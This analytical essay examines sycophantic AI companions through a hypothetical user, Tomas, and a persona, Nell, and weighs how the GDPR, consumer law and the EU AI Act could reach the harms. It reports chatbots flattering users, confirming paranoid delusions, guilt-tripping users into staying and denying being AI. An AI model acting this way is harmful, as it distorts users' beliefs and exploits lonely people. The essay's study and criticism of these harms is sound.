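Whether agreement misleads someone depends on how they interpret it. Suppose Tomas thinks it 60% likely that his brother was mainly to blame. He has a sensible friend who would take his side 80% of the time if he were right and 30% of the time if he were wrong. If the friend takes his side, Tomas should raise his estimate to 80%:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

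Nell's replies support him whether he is right or wrong, so he learns nothing about his brother from them and should stay at 60%. If he gives a reply from Nell the same weight as his friend's opinion, he will reach 80% after one conversation and 91% after a second.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about how a perfectly logical person would respond to confirming evidence, and tests it by asking people to discover a rule. A popular chatbot's default replies made participants more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. There is also some evidence that people mistake flattery for an independent opinion. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

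Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence on the other side. They gave about 1,500 Americans a range of decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest a sum. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who talked to it, those who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than their counterparts who decided alone.

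Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart, but it brought opponents closer together. It also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on problems with a correct answer. A version instructed to make people confident in the view they already leaned towards brought opponents together less, but did not drive them further apart than they were without a chatbot.

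Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the replies. In the example, Tomas would discount Nell's support. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, which fits this explanation.

The two sets of findings may be compatible. In an investment problem, the participant can describe the whole situation, and the chatbot can point out something they have missed. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only one person's account, so once the user has discounted the flattery, they may have little left to learn from it. If so, sycophancy does the most harm in the personal matters that people bring to companion chatbots, although neither team tested this directly.

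### Coming back for more

Ibrahim and colleagues studied the later part of the loop over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The software kept no history between conversations.

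By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, and no less humble about what they knew.

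In a separate experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice and then discussed their problem with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the problem through.

The study therefore supports the last step of the loop better than the middle one. Three weeks of agreement did not visibly increase people's confidence, but it made them slightly more willing to turn to the chatbot instead of someone who might have corrected them. Because the chatbots had no memory, a strict limit on storing data would not have prevented this shift.

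### What Anthropic found in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, looked for signs of weakened judgement in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

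One example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above woodland she cares about. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is short of time.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

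| Type | A severe case | Frequency of severe cases | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 | Sycophantic validation |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | Verdicts on someone's character |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | Complete scripts for the user to follow |

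Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would involve severe distortion of beliefs.

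They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, and some of them wrote, "It wasn't me."

The rates for severe cases are rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that wrongly marking one ordinary conversation in a thousand as severe would produce more cases than the researchers found. The study may also have missed some harm, because the screening lost roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Claude is a general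 assistant, so the rates may be quite different on Replika or Character.AI.

### Why good ratings prove little

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated interactions and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Users gave a thumbs up less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that was not their own, but still more often than average when they had adopted a false belief.

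The last result is a serious problem for any test based on users' preferences, because users rate a conversation with the same judgement it may have damaged. Someone who sends a cruel message to his girlfriend can see what it did and blame the chatbot. But if a conversation has convinced him that his colleagues are spying on him, he will rate it highly because he thinks it revealed the truth.

Consent has the same weakness. If Hearth asked Tomas every month whether he wanted to continue, his answer would depend on his opinions of Nell and of the brother he might otherwise have called. Nell's replies would have shaped much of both opinions.

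Ratings can also mislead when nobody has a false belief. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. In studies with about 400 people, who discussed policies or asked for help with emails, participants rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and the most sycophantic version about as highly as the ordinary one. Participants had not seen the accuracy test, but a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would also have missed the problem.

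When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% said they most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. This group tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it had given the most useful advice.

High ratings are not evidence of harm, since a user may have valued other parts of the conversation or may want someone else to decide. People also do not always want more flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

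The users' regret suggests that the timing of ratings matters. Ratings collected some weeks after a chat, once people have seen the consequences, would probably be more informative than a thumbs up at the end of it. They still would not reveal false beliefs that users continue to hold.

### What reports of delusions can show

Since 2025, newspapers have reported on people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations in their data. In one group, users feared that someone was watching or following them. Claude treated social media posts, technical faults and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Over dozens of exchanges, the users came to suspect elaborate plots involving relatives, colleagues or intelligence services. Some asked "am I crazy?" and took Claude's reassurance as further proof.

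In another group, users came to see themselves as prophets, time travellers or divine beings. Some cited agreement from other chatbots as evidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers of similarly trained chatbots are not independent. In about 50 cases, users appeared to have acted on a false belief, for instance by ending a relationship or sending a confrontational message. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

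A full transcript is good evidence of how the software behaved. It can show whether the replies encouraged a belief, whether they ever suggested seeing a doctor, and how the user's claims changed from message to message. A single case is enough to prove that a safeguard failed.

The transcript cannot show that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. Long before computers existed, some people believed that neighbours or spies were persecuting them. Becoming ill may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot more, so the transcript may record a decline that was already under way. Press reports cannot show how common such cases are, because journalists mostly hear about the worst ones. Sharma and colleagues had a much larger sample but no medical histories. They worked from automated summaries to protect users' privacy, so the "delusions" they report are a program's classifications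 rather than diagnoses.

The rule-discovery experiment makes it more plausible that chatbots contribute to delusions, because it shows that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. But a wrong guess in a puzzle is very different from believing that one's family is part of a conspiracy. Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, so better evidence would probably have to come from comparing the medical records of heavy chatbot users with those of similar people who rarely use them.

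### When is it reasonable to defer?

According to Anthropic, most users in its study were not pressured. They asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer. People also defer to doctors, priests and older relatives, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring is not disempowering in itself. Some of the users who called Claude "Master" were role-playing.

Philosophers disagree about when deference is compatible with autonomy, the capacity to form and act on one's own beliefs and preferences. Procedural accounts, such as Gerald Dworkin's, look at how someone reached a decision rather than what they decided. On this view, a person can autonomously let someone else decide if they endorse the arrangement on reflection and nobody has manipulated that reflection. A man who lets a chatbot plan his meals because he finds cooking dull easily meets these conditions.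 Tomas is a harder case. He would say he trusts Nell because she understands him, but months of being told he was right helped create that trust.

Relational accounts emphasise that people develop and exercise their judgement with other people. Andrea Westlund argues that even a very deferential person can be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her commitments when someone questions them. Marina Oshana holds, more strictly, that a person under another's control lacks autonomy even if she is content. By Westlund's standard, Tomas could follow Nell's advice autonomously if he could explain his reasons to his colleague and would take her objections seriously. On a relational view, the three-week study is troubling because it suggests that sycophantic chatbots make people slightly less inclined to take their problems to anyone who might object. Knox and colleagues list a decline in human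 influence relative to AI influence among the harms companions may cause.

A doctor has more power over a patient than most chatbots have over a user, because she controls access to medicines and knows things he can't easily check. Sharma and colleagues use this comparison to explain why power creates only a potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is disempowered depends largely on whether the doctor serves what he considers his own interests. Medical training and ethics are partly meant to ensure that she does, and she also has to give unwelcome news. A friend has no such training, but he may know Tomas's brother, and he has to live with the results of bad advice.

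Nell offers neither kind of assurance. Hearth wrote her persona to take the user's side, and Hearth earns more when Tomas keeps talking to her. Deferring to a chatbot may still be sensible on a problem where Tomas can check the answer, such as estimating a tax bill.

Losing a skill does not always matter, either. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered. The loss matters when a person needs the skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their own values, as Tomas does when he has to decide whether he has been unfair to his brother.

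Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots which remember a user's values might distort their judgement less. If Tomas had written in January that he wanted to stay close to his brother, Hearth could remind him after the quarrel. But it would have to store a sensitive fact about his family to do so, and a regulator concerned only with minimising data might prefer it not to. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that personalisation may also make sycophancy worse.

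## Could data-protection law reach these harms if it were read more broadly?

Some defenders of data protection respond to the full-compliance test by arguing that Hearth never really complied, because the GDPR also contains broader duties. If they are right, stopping a company from manipulating its users does not require a new law.

Suppose Tomas writes goodnight and Nell answers, "Fine, go. I'll be here on my own, like every night." Generating that reply counts as processing, so it must be fair under Article 5. Hearth must also build fairness into its product under Article 25 and assess high risks under Article 35. An authority that finds a breach can order changes and impose a fine. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Articles 25 and 35, it is €10 million or 2%.

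### Fairness

The GDPR doesn't define fairness, and its language versions use different terms for it. The French text requires processing to be *loyale*, and the German one requires *Treu und Glauben*, or good faith. The legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared several versions in *The Concept of Fairness in the GDPR* (2020) and concluded that fairness obliges a company to reduce the imbalance of power between itself and the people whose data it holds. On that view, a company that gives people an honest privacy notice can still be processing their data unfairly.

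The European Data Protection Board takes a similar position in its 2020 guidelines on Article 25. It treats processing as unfair if it is unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading, and adds that companies should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. Nell's plea, which works by making a lonely man feel guilty, fits that description well.

The board has also enforced fairness as a separate duty. In December 2022 it instructed the Irish authority to find that Meta had treated Facebook and Instagram users unfairly, as well as informing them badly. In 2023 it did the same with TikTok, whose pop-ups had nudged children to make their accounts and videos public. The Irish authority fined TikTok €345 million for this and other breaches.

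The TikTok case shows that fairness can cover persuasive design. But TikTok was steering children towards a choice about who could see their data, while Nell's plea steers Tomas towards staying up late. The Court of Justice has offered little support for a broader reading, and in *Bara* (2015), a case under the GDPR's predecessor, it treated fairness mainly as a duty to inform people. No court or authority appears to have held that a chatbot's tone made its processing unfair, and the Garante did not try to do so in the Replika case.

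### Protection by design and the risk assessment

The most detailed attempt to apply the GDPR to a companion app in this way is *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (Dewitte and De Ketelaere, 2023), made to the Belgian data protection authority in April 2023. A Belgian man had killed himself after conversations with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. The complaint accused the company of failing to identify and reduce the risks of its chatbots.

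They argue that the duty to assess risks doesn't depend on Article 35. Articles 5(2), 24 and 25 require every controller to take measures suited to the risks of its processing, which it can't do without working out what those risks are. Article 35 only adds formalities for the most dangerous cases. They also cite Recital 75, which lists physical, material and non-material damage among the possible results of processing, so the assessment would have to cover dependency and self-harm as well as data leaks.

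In their view, a proper assessment of Chai would have involved psychologists, sociologists and ethicists as well as engineers and lawyers, and ideally a sample of users, including minors. Such a group might have noticed that Chai ranked its most popular chatbots by user engagement and average conversation length, which encouraged their creators to keep users talking. The company's co-founder had described its audience as mostly teenagers.

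Dewitte and De Ketelaere also read the transparency rules broadly. Recital 39 says people should know the risks of processing, so on their reading a privacy notice that omits emotional dependency would be incomplete. *Companionship without privacy*, an article on the same apps, calls leaving out such risks "deception by omission". Chai's policy did not mention them, and it used words like "may" 68 times.

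The European guidelines on DPIAs support part of this reading. Under them, "rights and freedoms" mainly means privacy and data protection, but can include other fundamental rights, such as freedom of thought. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects mental integrity. On this reading, Hearth's assessment would be defective.

However, a DPIA is only a procedure. If Hearth wrote that pleas might make some users dependent, and that it would cap them at one a night, an authority would have to decide whether that limit was acceptable. Article 35 gives it no standard for that, so the answer would again depend on fairness. Article 25 has the same weakness, since it requires companies to implement the data-protection principles effectively but adds no new ones. Dewitte nevertheless returned to Article 25 in an academic article, *Better alone than in bad company* (2024), which proposes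 data protection by design as a response to the risks of companion chatbots.

The complaint asked for a ban on the processing, a fine and a common European position. No decision appears to be public. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, identified only two companion apps that had faced GDPR fines, Replika and Character.AI, both in Italy.

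The Character.AI decision of July 2026 goes somewhat further than the Replika one. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of regulation, reports that the Garante found breaches of Article 35, on risk assessment, and Article 25(2), which requires protective default settings. It does not list a breach of the fairness principle. The case shows that an authority will punish a companion company over its risk assessment, but not that it will do so because the assessment left out manipulation.

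### Automated decisions and sensitive inferences

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in the 2023 SCHUFA case. It held that a German credit agency made such a decision when it calculated a person's score, if a bank then relied heavily on that score in refusing a loan.

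Even on this reading, Nell's plea is hard to describe as a decision about Tomas. The software selects words, as it does for every reply, and no single reply changes his position much. The European guidelines on Article 22 accept that targeted advertising can sometimes have a significant effect, particularly if it uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. Their example is someone in financial difficulties who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. A companion app would come closer to falling under Article 22 if it scored each person's attachment and automatically charged the most attached users more.

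The rules on sensitive data have a wider reach. The Court of Justice's 2022 ruling on inferred data concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 the Court decided that an online order for non-prescription medicine is health data, even if the customer may be buying it for someone else. If an order for sleeping tablets is health data, so is a message about lying awake and crying. A company that calculated a "loneliness score" from such messages would probably be processing health data too, and would need explicit consent.

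But Tomas has already given explicit consent. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, proposes "inference protection", a stricter rule for this kind of case. Companies would have to identify when their systems infer someone's emotional state, mental health, sexuality or political views, and then meet higher standards for necessity, transparency, storage and user control. A regulator would also ask whether the company had used an inference to shape the person's behaviour.

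Inference protection would stop Hearth from detecting that Tomas was low and choosing a plea for that reason, but not from using a plea written for all its customers, which requires no inference about anyone. The experiments on warm personalities and on farewells suggest that such general-purpose tactics account for much of the effect. Chesterman doesn't expect privacy law to handle everything either, and he combines inference protection with other "relationship rules", such as telling users whether a system is optimised to support or retain them. He writes that a companion engineered for engagement is a problem of manipulation as well as privacy.

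### What authorities have said about companions and deceptive design

Part of what Nell does fits the term "emotional steering" in the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on deceptive design patterns, finalised in 2023. The term means using words or images that play on people's feelings to influence their choices. One of the board's examples is a social network that tells people who want to delete their accounts only about the consequences that might discourage them.

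If Nell had begged Tomas not to leave while he was deleting his account, the guidelines would fit almost exactly, although the board wrote them for social media. An authority could say that Hearth had obstructed his right to erasure. But the guidelines don't cover the same plea at bedtime, because Tomas is not making a choice about his data then, and the board limits its definition of deceptive patterns to such choices.

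The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers more than people's choices about their data. The chapter on AI companions in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) warns of "data extraction through intimacy", in which constant validation and attachment gradually lead users to reveal more about themselves and people they know. It also warns that companions can influence purchases and political opinions, undermine autonomy, and create "emotional echo chambers" that leave people less able to handle disagreement.

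The chapter classes most of these dangers as "other risks", linked to the erosion of privacy, and does not identify a GDPR article that would prohibit them. The report looks ahead to possible risks, and private companies have no duty to follow it. But it shows that data-protection officials have noticed the emotional risks, which weakens the claim that their profession has trained them to look only at records.

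The Dutch data protection authority went further and, in February 2025, published tests of nine popular apps for companionship and mental health. It found that many of the chatbots evaded questions about whether they were AI or denied it, and that they handled users in crisis badly and rarely referred them to professional help. It also criticised features that encourage heavy use, such as ending replies with a question.

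These tests show that a data authority can examine a conversation. But the Dutch authority published them in its regular report on AI and algorithm risks, as part of its additional role as the country's coordinator of algorithm supervision, and they did not lead directly to GDPR fines. An authority with only a data-protection mandate might find such tests harder to justify.

### Emotion, vulnerability and loyalty

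Several scholars have tried to give the broad reading a firmer basis. In *Data Protection Law and Emotion* (2024), Damian Clifford argues that critics underestimate the GDPR. People's decisions always involve emotion, so he sees no reason to give up on protecting users' control over their data just because they don't decide calmly. His main case study is emotional AI, which detects feelings and responds to them. It fits a companion chatbot that analyses the emotion in a user's voice better than one that makes the same emotional pleas to every user.

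Malgieri develops his account of power in *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023). He treats vulnerability as layered and partly dependent on a person's relationship with the company, so nearly anyone can be vulnerable in some respect. Under this approach, companies would have to look for these layers in their risk assessments and design their products accordingly. Besides checking that Tomas was an adult, Hearth would have to consider that he was newly divorced, that he knew nobody in the city, and that six months with Nell had added a further layer of vulnerability.

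This partly addresses the complaint by Teo and colleagues that the law misses vulnerabilities which emerge through conversation. But to find out which customers are vulnerable, Hearth would need to analyse their messages more closely, which would create the inferences that Chesterman wants to restrict. It could avoid this by designing the persona as if every user might be lonely.

Richards and Hartzog propose a more direct rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would forbid a company that people trust with their information to process data or design digital tools in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Because the duty covers design, it would probably apply to Nell's plea even if Hearth sent it to everyone and stored nothing. Comparing such a company to a lawyer or doctor is apt, since people confide in AI companions much as they do in professionals.

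Someone's best interests can be hard to determine. A plea that keeps Tomas up until two in the morning serves only Hearth, but a warm persona may comfort him in the evening and weaken his friendships over the year. Lina Khan and David Pozen, criticising a related proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders and can hardly be loyal to users if its profits depend on exploiting them. Defenders can reply that this is a reason to change the business model. The duty of loyalty is also a proposal for American law, and European authorities could adopt it only by reading it into the fairness principle. The French text gives them some support, since it uses *loyale* for "fair".

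### Nell's message under each provision

Whether the GDPR would cover the plea depends a good deal on how Hearth came to send it. The assessments below assume Hearth has done everything else correctly, including obtaining explicit consent.

| Provision | The same plea to every customer at bedtime | A plea sent because the software inferred that he is lonely | A plea made while he is deleting his account |
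|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, Article 5(1)(a) | Arguable, but without precedent | Probably caught, since Hearth exploits a known vulnerability | Very probably caught |
| Protection by design, Article 25 | Caught only if the plea is unfair | Probably caught | Very probably caught |
| Impact assessment, Article 35 | Hearth should assess the risk, but the article doesn't ban the plea | Hearth must assess it more thoroughly | Hearth should assess it |
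| Automated decisions, Article 22 | Not caught | Probably not caught | Not caught |
| Sensitive data, Article 9 | Not caught | Caught only if the consent doesn't cover this use | Not caught |
| Guidelines on deceptive design | Outside their definition | Outside their definition | Emotional steering |
| Inference protection (proposed) | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Duty of loyalty (proposed) | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |

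A broad reading is therefore strongest where Hearth uses what it knows about Tomas or obstructs his data rights. More ordinarily, a company writes one clingy persona for all its users, and applying the law to that case depends almost entirely on an untested interpretation of one word in Article 5.

### Where the broad reading runs out

Even if a court accepted that interpretation, it would apply only while the company processes personal data. Suppose Hearth sold an app that ran entirely on Tomas's phone and sent nothing back. Hearth would probably not be the controller of his chats, and the GDPR exempts what people do with data in their private lives. Nell could make the same plea, and a data authority would have no case. A company could thus avoid supervision of its persona by choosing the most private design.

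A more general worry is that the law would have no limit. Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that almost any information may soon count as personal data, because sensors and analysis can relate nearly anything to somebody. The GDPR would then impose demanding duties everywhere, and nobody could properly comply with them or enforce them. A broad reading of fairness would extend the law differently, by adding to companies' duties whenever it applies.

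Suppose a charity emails a named donor that a child will go hungry unless she gives again. The charity has processed her address and tried to make her feel guilty, so if Nell's plea is unfair processing, the email might be too. In 2016 and 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner fined 13 charities over their use of donors' data, mostly for secretly estimating the donors' wealth. None were fined for the tone of their letters, and Britain left pressure on donors to a separate fundraising regulator.

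An authority could distinguish the two cases. The charity's claim about the child may be true, but the claim that Nell is sitting alone is false. Hearth also makes its plea within a relationship it has encouraged Tomas to trust, and it profits when he stays. These distinctions are sound, but they concern honesty, trust and commercial pressure, and an authority would find little in the text of the GDPR to help it draw them.

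Purtova suggested that lawmakers stop relying on the concept of personal data and deal directly with harms that come from the use of information. She did not conclude that people should have less protection. Critics of regulation use her phrase differently. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) blames the authorities for turning the GDPR into a "law of everything" through their interpretations, and predicts that they will read any new exemptions narrowly.

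Authorities have used the GDPR against harmful AI output in at least one case outside companionship. In October 2025 the Garante ordered a halt to Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images from photographs of real people. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes the order as a precedent for requiring safeguards in proportion to the risks a generative AI service creates. The precedent only partly helps companion users, because a fake nude harms its victim through a false image that is their personal data, while Nell's sentence about being alone contains no information about Tomas.

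### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The European Commission's proposed GDPR amendments, part of its Digital Omnibus, are not law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their negotiating position. Talks to settle the final text come next.

The Commission wanted to define personal data relative to each organisation, so that the same file could be personal data for one company but not for another that couldn't identify anyone from it. The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS objected forcefully, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The member states sided with them, and the Council would keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and similar details with codes (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on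 Digital Omnibus*). A narrower definition might have let an outside model supplier that receives coded chats from a companion app claim that the chats were no longer personal data in its hands.

The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22, but the first Council draft removed them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups. Since Article 22 barely applies to a companion's replies, the outcome will make little difference to someone like Tomas. A less noticed proposal on Article 35, to create a common European template for DPIAs, could matter more. If the template included a question about emotional dependency, every companion company would have to answer it. Otherwise, many would probably leave the subject out.

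The change most likely to affect companion users concerns AI training. The Commission proposed stating explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the companies' interests and that people have an unconditional right to object. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council's position also makes it easier to use personal data for training. The Austrian privacy group noyb says the Council's position opens "massive loopholes for AI". If the final law follows this approach, a company like Hearth may no longer need to ask before training on a customer's ordinary messages, and customers would have to find out about the training and object.

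The Commission's Omnibus would leave the fairness principle and Article 25 essentially unchanged, so it would not prevent a broad reading or settle whether that reading is correct. It would mainly weaken data protection where the law already fits companion apps best.

### What data protection does well

Companion apps hold records that few other businesses have, such as sexual fantasies, confessions and complaints about named relatives. The AI Accountability Lab examined five of them (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and found basic failures in how they handle this data. Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use personal data for "any purpose", and HiWaifu's policy left it unclear whether third parties could receive conversations. All five mentioned using data to train AI, without a clear and valid legal basis.

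Replika described training as necessary for its contract with users, which would leave them no say in it. The researchers doubt this, because Replika doesn't need to train a model for future customers in order to answer a current one. *Companionship without privacy* had similarly objected to Replika's use of the contract basis for personalisation, arguing that the company could offer a chatbot without personalisation. A data-protection authority could act on findings like these without a new theory of fairness.

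The lab also counted 276 deceptive or manipulative design patterns, and it noted that some companions expressed hurt or confusion when users said they would stop using the app. It reported these design problems separately from the breaches of data-protection law. It recommended addressing them through stricter AI rules and modernised consumer law, even though its researchers know the GDPR well and had briefed the Irish data authority on their findings.

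Leaks are another clear case for data protection. In September 2024 hackers took data from Muah.AI, a site offering AI girlfriends. According to Have I Been Pwned, a service that catalogues breaches, the stolen data included 1.9 million email addresses and users' image prompts, which were often sexual. Anyone with the file could connect a fantasy to a work address. The GDPR requires companies to match their security to the risk, report a breach to the authority within 72 hours in most cases, and warn users if it puts them at high risk. It also requires them to keep less data for less time, which helps because hackers can't steal deleted transcripts.

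Outsiders can also obtain records lawfully. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) describes a copyright case in which news publishers sought logs of ChatGPT's output as evidence. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. The users had no part in the dispute, and only limits on what a company stores could have kept their conversations out of it entirely.

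The sale of a company raises a similar problem. If an advertising business bought all the shares in Hearth, Hearth would remain the controller and its promises to Tomas would still bind it. If the buyer took only the customer database, it would become a new controller. It would need its own lawful basis and have to tell Tomas who it was, and it could not freely use his confessions for advertising. Germany's data protection authorities said in 2024 that a seller needs customers' consent before transferring sensitive data in such a deal. Nearly everything Nell's users write could fall under that rule. American companies, by contrast, commonly reserve the right in their privacy policies to transfer customer data in a sale.

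Data-protection law can also produce evidence for cases outside its scope. Tomas can demand a copy of his conversations, and the data authority can require Hearth to hand over information needed for an investigation, which could include the instructions behind Nell's persona. A transcript with the same plea on ninety consecutive nights, together with an instruction to keep users from leaving, would be useful to a consumer authority or a court even if the data authority decided it had no power to judge the plea.

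## Do consumer law and the EU AI Act close the gap?

A consumer authority with ninety nights of Nell's pleas could ask whether Hearth had pressured Tomas into paying or staying, without having to show that the company had mishandled any data. The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems. Consumer law and the AI Act both apply to the conversation itself, which data-protection authorities have mostly left alone. But their drafters had other victims in mind, and neither law clearly protects a lonely adult who becomes dependent over six months.

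### Two bans in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act sets conditions for using AI, but Article 5 bans some practices outright. Two of these bans concern manipulation. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine for breaching it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
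|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Materially distorts it |
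| Harm | Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these elements. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

A subliminal technique works below the threshold of awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. Nell's pleas are in plain text, so an authority would have to show that they were purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Tomas knows that Nell is software, but that would not be a defence for Hearth, because the act's preamble covers techniques that people are aware of and still cannot resist.

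The word "purposefully" seems to require a plan. Hearth had one, since it instructed the persona to ask another question whenever a user tried to leave. The guidelines also allow for systems that learn manipulative behaviour from their training data or from people's ratings, without anyone at the company intending it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and encouraged him to divorce his wife, presumably without anyone at Microsoft having asked for that. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) mentions this as a possible example of such a system.

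The distortion of behaviour can be the system's objective or its effect. Tomas's clearest distorted decision was buying the annual plan after Nell's hints about voice calls. An authority could also point to the nights when he stayed online. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues showed that hinting at something more to say can keep people talking, so an effect on behaviour is easy to demonstrate. It is harder to show that the hint impaired their ability to decide, because someone who stays for a minute and a half out of curiosity may be thinking clearly.

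### Is loneliness a vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a listed vulnerability, distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. It may be the better ban for companion chatbots because it doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. Tomas is 54, has no disability and earns a surveyor's salary, so his case depends on whether being newly divorced in an unfamiliar city is a "specific social or economic situation".

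Under the guidelines, loneliness probably isn't covered by the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The guidelines include some temporary circumstances, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness because anybody can experience it. An app that used a man's debts to sell him a loan could therefore break the ban. One that used his loneliness to sell him voice calls probably would not, though it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). The exclusion is unfortunate because loneliness is the weakness companion chatbots are most likely to exploit.

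Rebrean and Malgieri (2025), in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, favour a more contextual reading. They take the layered account of vulnerability that Malgieri developed for data protection and apply it to the act. Under that account, Tomas's divorce, his isolation and his months with Nell would all count. Article 7 gives this reading some support, because the Commission must consider imbalances of power, including those due to knowledge or social circumstances, when it decides which uses of AI to add to the high-risk list. But the list in Article 5(1)(b) is closed, and courts usually hesitate to extend a prohibition that carries such heavy fines.

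### Harm that builds slowly

Under the guidelines, psychological harm can meet the requirement of "significant harm". One of their examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to attach people to it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicide among the possible results. They also direct authorities to consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the affected people are. SciencesPo's clinic and BEUC complain that the requirement often excludes psychological harm, but this is too pessimistic as a description of the law.

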